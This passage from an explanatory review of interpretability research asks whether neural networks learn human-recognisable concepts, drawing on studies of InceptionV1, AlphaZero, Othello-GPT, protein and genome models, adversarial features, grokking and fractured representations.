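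### Squeezing the network

Cammarata trained versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, even though superposition is more likely in smaller networks. The smaller networks used broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in a small version covered many kinds of car, while a larger version had different neurons for particular kinds.

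He also cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Two others responded to circular shapes.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy model, packing features together helps when they are rare, but curves appear somewhere in almost every photograph. When features are common, the toy model predicts that a network will drop some of them instead. And if two features usually occur together, storing their average compresses them well, which alone would produce broad, sensible neurons. The small networks with a general car neuron are a better test, because any particular kind of car is rare.

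However, an earlier study of the same classifier found that some recognisable features don't have a neuron to themselves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several meanings into features with clearer ones. Superposition would explain this, but so would features whose directions don't line up with individual neurons.

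Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's comparison, autoencoder features responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons. That would count against using autoencoders to find cleaner features in his networks, but the curve detectors would still be missing.

### How a neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalisation, which he compares to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In his example from language, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "do it yourself". According to Leiphone, he also describes an image neuron that might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers. It could then extend by colour to other yellow things, by shape to round things, and by setting to dogs in flower fields, and eventually respond to green broccoli. A person who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the network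 had combined them at random.

The arithmetic of gradient descent offers a simple reason for neurons to grow this way. For a ReLU neuron, one example changes the incoming weights by:

change = −(step size × slope of the loss for this neuron's activation × input), if the neuron is active

change = 0, if it is inactive

A neuron can learn only from inputs that already activate it at least slightly, and those inputs will usually share something with what it detects. Unrelated inputs can still activate a neuron by accident, especially early in training, and gradient descent may then strengthen its response to them. Any new inputs a neuron learns to detect are therefore likely, but not certain, to be related to those it already detects.

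Whether two concepts are related also depends on the network's measure of similarity. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "tornado". We can't tell from the trained neuron whether two unrelated concepts share it, or whether they are related because the words have similar endings and Colorado has tornadoes.

Watching neurons during training is a better test, because recursive generalisation predicts that a neuron's meaning changes in a series of small steps. Retraining the network from different random starts would also help. If concepts share a neuron only to save space, many pairings are almost equally good, so the pairings should change from run to run. But if neurons extend from one concept to similar ones, cats should repeatedly be paired with foxes and other things of a similar shape.

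Cammarata says he has seen the pattern of growth wherever he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of the retrained original InceptionV1. But all this evidence comes from him and his colleagues. In mid-October 2026, DeepTech noted that nobody had independently reproduced the findings, and that the experiments supporting superposition remained valid. The tests on language models that followed in November did not repeat the retraining, the squeezed layer or the growth histories. Researchers who want to check the findings could most easily start with the image networks, which are small by current standards.

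Even if other teams get the same results, the retraining is evidence only about how a network arranges information among its neurons. The original InceptionV1 could already recognise its 1,000 classes, so its last layer must have contained the information needed to tell a sports car from a taxi, even though people couldn't tell what the individual neurons represented. Both networks were trained on the same photographs to produce the same labels, which people had chosen. That alone could explain much of what the readable neurons represent, particularly in the layer closest to the output.

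## Do networks learn human concepts without human words or labels?

According to the inheritance explanation, networks contain human concepts because people put them in the data. People wrote the text that language models learn from. They also took the photographs that image classifiers learn from, usually with a recognisable object in the middle, and chose the labels. To predict when a writer will use the word "wheel", a language model has to track what writers mean by it. A classifier that didn't distinguish beagles from terriers would get their labels wrong.

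This explains concepts that match a label or a common word. It is less convincing for concepts that nobody labelled, such as the car windows in InceptionV1 or the aeroplane neuron in a network trained only to name scenes. But people chose to photograph cars and aeroplanes, so even these concepts could have a human source. The best test is to remove that source and check whether the concepts still appear.

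### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues raised this worry themselves in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), and chose a network that avoids much of it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from random starting weights by playing against itself, and never saw a human game. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead. The network then learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won.

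The team defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple concept gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took many of the harder ones from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for ideas such as mobility and king safety. They also wrote 116 of their own, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure.

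For every concept, they trained a linear probe on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many points in the network's training. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games. Because each block has 16,384 activations, they penalised probes that used many of them. They also trained probes on the network's raw input, to see what its layers had added, and trained others to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just any target.

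Many of the concepts became much easier to read during training, often starting about 32,000 steps into the million-step run. The probe for Stockfish's overall score did very badly at first, began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. By 64,000 steps, its R² had passed 0.75 at the tenth block. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later blocks. A second training run gave very similar results.

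The team also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

Some concepts never became readable, particularly ones about pawns. The penalty that limits the probe to a few activations may be partly responsible, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the probe could miss some of them. In other cases, the probe's errors reflected a real difference between the programs. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such captures, so its formula doesn't need to account for them.

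These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks learn human concepts only by copying people. The probes performed poorly early in training, which also makes it unlikely that the probes themselves learned the harder concepts. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and they did not change the activations to test whether the network used what the probe detected. They also chose which concepts to look for, while *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games.

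People still shaped AlphaZero's training. They invented chess, and AlphaZero's designers gave it a separate map of the board for each kind of piece, so it never had to discover that queens and pawns are different. It did have to learn which arrangements of pieces help a player win. Chess players developed ideas such as king safety for the same purpose, so AlphaZero's concepts may match theirs because they shared a task as well as a board.

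### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT had to learn even the layout of the board from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to predict the next move in a game. Each square was treated as a word and each game as a sentence. The training data contained only moves, with no description of the rules, the board or which squares were next to each other.

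After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the network also did well on games unlike those it was trained on. When researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games, including those with that opening, was still only 0.02%.

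The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same layer of an untrained network. The researchers also altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model therefore used its representation of the board to predict moves. The AlphaZero study had not tested for this kind of use.

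The linear probes failed because the researchers had asked about the wrong concept. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. We can code the player to move as 1 for Black and −1 for White, and the disc's owner as 1 for that player and −1 for the opponent. Then:

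colour of the disc = player to move × owner

The result is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. This has the same form as the category "red square or blue circle", which no straight line can separate from the other objects. A linear probe was enough to detect "mine" and "yours", and simple addition along those directions could control the model's moves.

People looking at an Othello board see black and white discs, but a player choosing a move needs to know which discs are their own and which are their opponent's. Both descriptions are familiar to people. Othello-GPT learned to use the second, which suited its task, without being given the board in that form. AlphaZero's designers had supplied the board that way.

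None of this required human strategy. When Li and colleagues trained the model on championship games instead of random ones, the best probe's error was much higher, at 9.4%. But they had only about 112,000 championship games for training, so the amount of data may explain the difference. The result doesn't depend on one architecture either. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar features of the board.

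### Proteins and genomes

Protein models learn from sequences that nobody designed, unlike board games, whose rules people made. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict some of them from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small model called ESM-2, which turned the 320 numbers in each layer's representation into 10,420 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record what is known about proteins, such as where other molecules bind to them.

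They scored each match by combining precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One feature responds to only two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires outside these regions, but its recall is only 0.011, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for finding regions, but a feature can score highly without marking the whole region that a biologist would.

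| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in a layer (F1 above 0.5) | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates of the representation | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features, with the model's weights shuffled | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most important because it shows that the model learned the biological concepts in training. The shuffled model had hundreds of features for single amino acids, much like the single-word features Heap and colleagues found in randomised language models, but it had none for the biological concepts.

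The contrast between the first two rows is weaker than it looks, because the dictionary has over 30 times as many features as the layer has coordinates. The 46 matches are 14% of the coordinates, and Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou take the contrast as evidence of superposition, but concepts can fail to line up with single coordinates without superposition, as colour and shape did in the mixed network.

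Genome models provide similar evidence from DNA. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene's message that cells keep, and introns, the parts they cut out. It also reports features for places where proteins attach to DNA and for prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Evo 2's autoencoder features were more interpretable than its raw representations in 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations. In 26 of those 42, F1 was above 0.7.

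The prophage feature shows how a convincing match can weaken on more data. Bacteria store snippets of viral DNA as a defence, and the feature fired on these too. It still fired after the Evo 2 team scrambled the snippets, so it wasn't just recognising memorised viral sequences. But in *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636 after they smoothed and filtered the signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

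"Prophage" may therefore be only an approximate name for what the feature detects. When Lindsey and colleagues checked 305 other regions that genome models had flagged as viral, many were other kinds of mobile DNA. A model could easily group these with prophages because their sequences look alike, even though biologists separate them.

Evo 2's training also included some human knowledge. Its developers gave extra weight to regions around genes that biologists had already annotated, and in a later stage they inserted tags giving each organism's classification. The model could use these tags, though it wasn't trained to predict them. But nobody labelled the exons for it. Such features most likely come from regularities in the data, because evolution preserves the parts of a sequence that matter and biologists name many of the same parts. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly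 store such patterns rather than the physics of folding.

### What people judge to be similar

Most of these concepts are specialist ones. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks organise everyday objects as people do, using 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 people. For each judgement, a person saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. For a network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and even a perfect model of those choices would match only about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

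A network's size and architecture made little difference, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, had a correlation of only 0.10 with how well a network agreed with people. The best networks had learned either from pictures with captions or from a huge private collection of labelled images. Their scores reached 60 to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling, but only after the researchers had fitted a linear transformation to human judgements. People therefore had to supply the weight given to each property.

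The study can't separate the effect of human words from the effect of more varied data. Captions are full of human concepts, but the network trained on labelled images without captions did about as well as those trained with them, and both kinds of data were far more varied than ImageNet. Human labels alone weren't enough, because the lowest scores for most concepts came from AlexNet and EfficientNets, which had learned from ImageNet's labels. More data of the same kind may not help much either, since the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images and the networks trained on them matched people about equally well.

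Agreement also depended on the concept. Networks represented animals and food well, but did poorly on objects connected with sport or royalty, especially if trained only on ImageNet. A likely reason is that objects such as a crown and a throne look nothing alike and belong together only because of how people use them. Networks trained on captions or on the private collection did much better on sport.

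*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) later found the same general weakness. Unmodified vision models did poorly on almost every set of human similarity judgements. Further training to bring them closer to people improved every model on every set, and the models then agreed with people about equally well, whatever their architecture or original data. Models can learn to organise objects as people do, but these models needed more human guidance.

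### Satellite images and the human brain

A better-controlled experiment changed only the pictures. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels or captions. Each copy had the same design and trained on 10 million images. One trained on ordinary photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells.

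The researchers compared the networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They fitted a linear map from a network's activations to the activity at each point in the brain, then measured the correlation between predicted and real activity for new pictures. Training raised this correlation for all three networks, but the one trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest, including in the first visual area of the brain and in part of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in more abstract processing.

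So a network can become more like the brain without being trained on the kinds of image people normally see. Raugel and colleagues attribute this to basic visual statistics that all three kinds of image share. They suggest that ordinary photographs increase the similarity more because brains also learn from such scenes. A simpler possible explanation is that the volunteers were looking at ordinary photographs, which resembled the training images of only one of the three networks. Recording people's responses to satellite images as well would help to separate these explanations.

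The scores are modest. For the largest network, trained on 1.7 billion photographs, the correlation averaged 0.09 across the brain, compared with 0.03 before training, though it reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point. Larger networks scored slightly but consistently higher. One with about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest scored 0.107, compared with 0.096. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that larger networks were no better at matching people's similarity judgements, which suggests that resembling brain activity and grouping objects as people do are partly separate abilities.

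The networks came to resemble the early visual areas of the brain quickly, but needed far more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex. These similarities don't identify particular concepts, because a linear map can predict brain activity from any mixture of features.

### Concepts that depend on people

Networks trained without human words or labels still learn some human concepts, mostly ones that are useful for their data or task. A model can't predict legal Othello moves well without tracking the discs, and a chess program that ignored threats would lose. Binding sites and gene boundaries leave patterns in biological sequences whether or not a biologist has named them. This is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict, and it means that networks can't be getting all their human concepts from human words or labels.

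Networks are more likely to need a human source for concepts that depend on human customs. A network could not learn about royalty from proteins or games of Othello, and networks learned the concept poorly even from labelled photographs. The same seems true of how much importance people give each property when they group things.

Everyday objects such as wheels and dogs lie between these cases, and there is much less evidence about them. DINOv3 learned without labels, but people took and selected the ordinary photographs it was trained on. Raugel and colleagues also did not check whether the network trained on satellite images had features that people could name. A more direct test would be to train a network on video from cameras that nobody aimed, then look for the familiar concepts inside it.

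## What do networks learn that people do not recognise?

A network trained to label dogs can learn any pattern that goes with dogs, including patterns nobody has noticed. Researchers have found such patterns in image classifiers. In other networks, they have found methods and strategies that people could understand only after careful study. Any explanation of why networks learn recognisable concepts must also allow for these cases.

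### Predictive patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that still makes a classifier give the wrong label. Many researchers saw these errors as quirks of the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter features that really do predict the label. With two classes coded as 1 and −1, they measured how useful a feature is by:

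usefulness = average of (label × feature)

A feature that is useful on ordinary images is robust if it stays useful after somebody makes the most damaging small change to every image, and non-robust if it does not.

A feature can be highly predictive even if people can't see it. Suppose that 10,000 pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that each averages 0.05 in pictures of cats and −0.05 in pictures of dogs. A single pixel barely helps to tell cats from dogs. But the sum of all the pixels averages 500 for cats and −500 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign almost always gives the right answer. Lowering every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, would make a classifier that uses this sum label the average cat picture a dog.

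To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a new class for each training picture.
3. They changed the picture slightly, until the classifier assigned it to the new class.
4. They labelled the changed picture with the new class.

To a person, the result looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". The team trained classifiers from scratch on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

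| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because the new class followed a fixed rule. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so a classifier that learned to call visible dogs "cats" would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new classifiers could succeed only by using something else in the pictures. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of visible features may have helped a little when the new class was random. Such traces can hardly explain the result for the fixed rule, where much stronger visible features pointed to the wrong class.

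Separately trained networks can also learn the same features that people don't recognise. In one experiment, researchers trained five architectures on pictures changed to fool one particular network. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

These features may be closer to what people perceive than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people were asked to pick the label a computer would give an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people do see. Others are artefacts of the data set, with no such connection.

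These experiments support the view that networks learn whatever regularities the data contain, but they undermine the assumption that people have names for those regularities. They also pose a problem for the inheritance explanation, because the networks learned features that people don't use even though people supplied all the original labels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a network will be both robust and interpretable only if its developers build human preferences into its training. One way to do this is to train a classifier to resist small changes to its input, which makes features that people can't see less useful.

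### Texture instead of shape

Networks can also rely on a property that people recognise but consider less important. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always named the shape. The image classifier ResNet-50 usually named the texture, and named the shape about 22% of the time.

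The same architecture came to rely mostly on shape, and became more robust, after the researchers trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. Later models have also relied more on shape, mostly with larger and more varied training sets. In 2023, a Google image model with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

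The original preference fits the simplicity bias, since a patch of elephant skin is easier to detect than the outline of an elephant. But the repainted photographs changed the preference without any change to the architecture, so the data must matter a great deal. In ordinary photographs, a network can use either the skin or the trunk to predict the label "elephant". This kind of mismatch is about how much weight a network gives to familiar concepts rather than whether it has them. Similarly, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks often contain the information behind people's similarity judgements but weight it differently.

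### Addition by going round a circle

A network can also solve a problem with concepts that people know but would not have thought to use. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Sums past 112 start again from 0, as on a clock.

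The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The team worked out how the network does the sum. It places each number a on several circles, at an angle of 2π × k × a ÷ 113, where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does by multiplying sines and cosines:

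cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It scores each possible answer c by adding up, over all the circles:

cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Each of these terms equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score barely higher than some of the wrong ones. With only k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five circles counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

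The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. The method emerged gradually. The circles were already forming while accuracy on new pairs was still low, and accuracy jumped only when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. That removal depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the team's networks did not generalise without such a penalty.

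Nobody taught the network trigonometry, so this case counts against the idea that networks get all their recognisable concepts from people. Memorising fitted the training pairs equally well, but the penalty favoured a method that also worked on new pairs, which supports explanations based on generalisation and inductive bias. The circle comes from the structure of the task, much as the months form a circle because the year repeats. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

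The number of frequencies a network uses is more arbitrary. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here, while transformers used far fewer. Someone who knew only that the task was addition would not have predicted either result.

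Networks seemed to need a messier method for multiplication with remainders, because they appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power and adding the exponents. With remainders after dividing by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the numbers are described by their exponents, the network's representation uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons form clear groups. A network can therefore look uninterpretable because researchers are looking for the wrong concepts, just as Othello-GPT's board was hard to read until they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

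### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, and it also learned ideas that strong players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for these ideas without specifying them in advance.

The team took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations z that satisfied, at every step:

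v · z(preferred sequence) ≥ v · z(worse sequence)

Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few neurons. Such a direction may represent the reason for the plan.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both of the next two tests. In the first, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it improved on new ones. Requiring that the earlier version not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second test, they checked whether the direction was easier to reconstruct from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

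Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
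| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from choosing AlphaZero's move 25% of the time to choosing it 47% of the time. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

The experiment was small, and the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped test this. The researchers did make this comparison with the AI students, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

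In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Players know every part of this plan, but the combination goes against their usual principles.

Schut and colleagues found it difficult to describe what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to apply concepts that nobody can yet describe, so a definition of "human-interpretable" that requires people to put the concept into words may be slightly too strict.

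The study supports the idea that a task can lead a network to useful concepts without human help. It is harder to reconcile with any claim that people and strong networks should arrive at the same concepts, because some of the world's best players had missed the ones in the study after centuries of human chess. It does fit Chan, Lang and Jenner's suggestion that people could quickly learn an unfamiliar natural abstraction. But the team kept only concepts they could teach to another network, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would be unable to learn.

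### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the idea that training produces tidy concepts, by comparing networks that produce the same output but arose in different ways.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. Users chose the pictures they liked, and the program made new ones by randomly changing the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

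Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical. Both networks take only positions as input, so the researchers could also draw each neuron's activation as a picture.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final output. Changing a weight usually distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

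The researchers call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do a job that one part could do, such as drawing both eye sockets. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains tidy features along directions that combine many neurons. They plotted the directions of greatest variation and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations. It is therefore unlikely that the trained network's features are tidy but rotated, although they could be rearranged in a more complicated way.

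They think the order of discovery matters most. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead optimised directly for the finished picture. In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, researchers used the same kind of evolution to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals.

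People chose the evolved network's ancestors at every step, and people like symmetry, so its tidy features may come largely from human taste. That would support a version of the inheritance explanation. The trained network had only one picture to learn. It was never trained to draw a second skull or a skull with its mouth open, so separating the parts had no benefit. Explanations based on many tasks or new combinations would not predict tidy features there. The comparison is a greater problem for the view that gradient descent alone favours concepts people recognise.

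Two later studies suggest that gradient descent can do better with help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that behaved almost identically to others and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons became more symmetrical. Three standard ways of removing weights did not have this effect. The best number of layers also differed between pictures.

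Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change while an AI judge still recognised the picture. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also count, so the score partly measures how well a network tolerates damage.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations. Training penalised the first network for activations that the second could not reconstruct. Some networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more symmetrical neurons, though the results varied with the random starting weights.

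The same method also sped up grokking. A transformer learning division with remainders normally needed about 98,000 training steps to generalise, even with weight decay, but only about 8,000 with the best version of the added penalty. Each step takes more computation, and the networks were small, but the result links regular representations to generalisation more directly than the skulls do.

### Whether large models are fractured too

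Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of counting. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb on one hand but not an ape with an extra thumb.

Such failures are weak evidence about what happens inside a model. GPT-3 might have had one method of adding and sometimes passed it the wrong numbers. Success is no better evidence, because the trained skull shows that a network can produce a perfect output even when its internal structure is disorganised. Kumar and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have learned a single, general way to count, or may just have covered more cases.

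Studies of models' internals are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that Othello-GPT tracks the board partly with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved on a particular square and two other squares are occupied. They also cite evidence that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. Some of Park's small transformers stored new cities outside the map they used for other cities.

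The narrow Othello rules are easy to state in words, so a fractured network can still be readable. Cammarata's high count of readable neurons doesn't rule out fracture, because a concept could be divided among many neurons that each have a clear description. Kumar and colleagues suggested that fracture probably causes neurons to have several meanings. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, are more cautious and don't assume that hard-to-interpret representations are bad.

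Sheppard and colleagues also give evidence that large language models have learned unified representations of some subjects: the models represent counting, colours and the days of the week along smooth, regular curves. But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. The researchers propose that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured representations of subjects with little.

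If this is right, the statistics of the data and the pressure to generalise would explain recognisable concepts well for common subjects but poorly for rare ones. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring fracture in one large model across subjects with different amounts of data.

### Stand-ins for concepts

The philosopher Boge (2024) calls these partial matches "functional concept proxies" in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. He thinks networks develop parts that function like a concept in some situations but fail in others in ways that show they are not that concept. A detector for elephant skin identifies elephants in ordinary photographs but fails on a cat with an elephant's texture.

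For Boge, having a concept takes more than responding correctly. An animal with a concept should be able to combine it with others in different ways, as a dog does if it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. The animal should also be able to use the concept when what it refers to is absent, and revise it after new experiences.

On this view, matching a neuron to a label on familiar examples shows only that the neuron can stand in for the concept on those examples. This supports the suspicion that inspection methods exaggerate the match, and it is a problem for any explanation that treats the match as complete. But people's concepts also fail in unfamiliar situations. Freiesleben treats learning a concept as a matter of degree, so a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. By that standard, many of Boge's proxies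 would be partly learned concepts.

Boge's larger worry is that a network's proxies may work too well, because the network has found real features of the world for which people have no concept. Boge calls this an "Actually Smart Hans", in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for networks that succeed by similar tricks.

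His examples include AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for about two-thirds of the test proteins, but biologists did not learn from it how a protein's sequence determines its shape. Schut and colleagues could teach some of AlphaZero's ideas through examples because they could compare a player's move in each chess puzzle with AlphaZero's choice. Where scientists have no such exercises, they may find it much harder to learn what a network has discovered.
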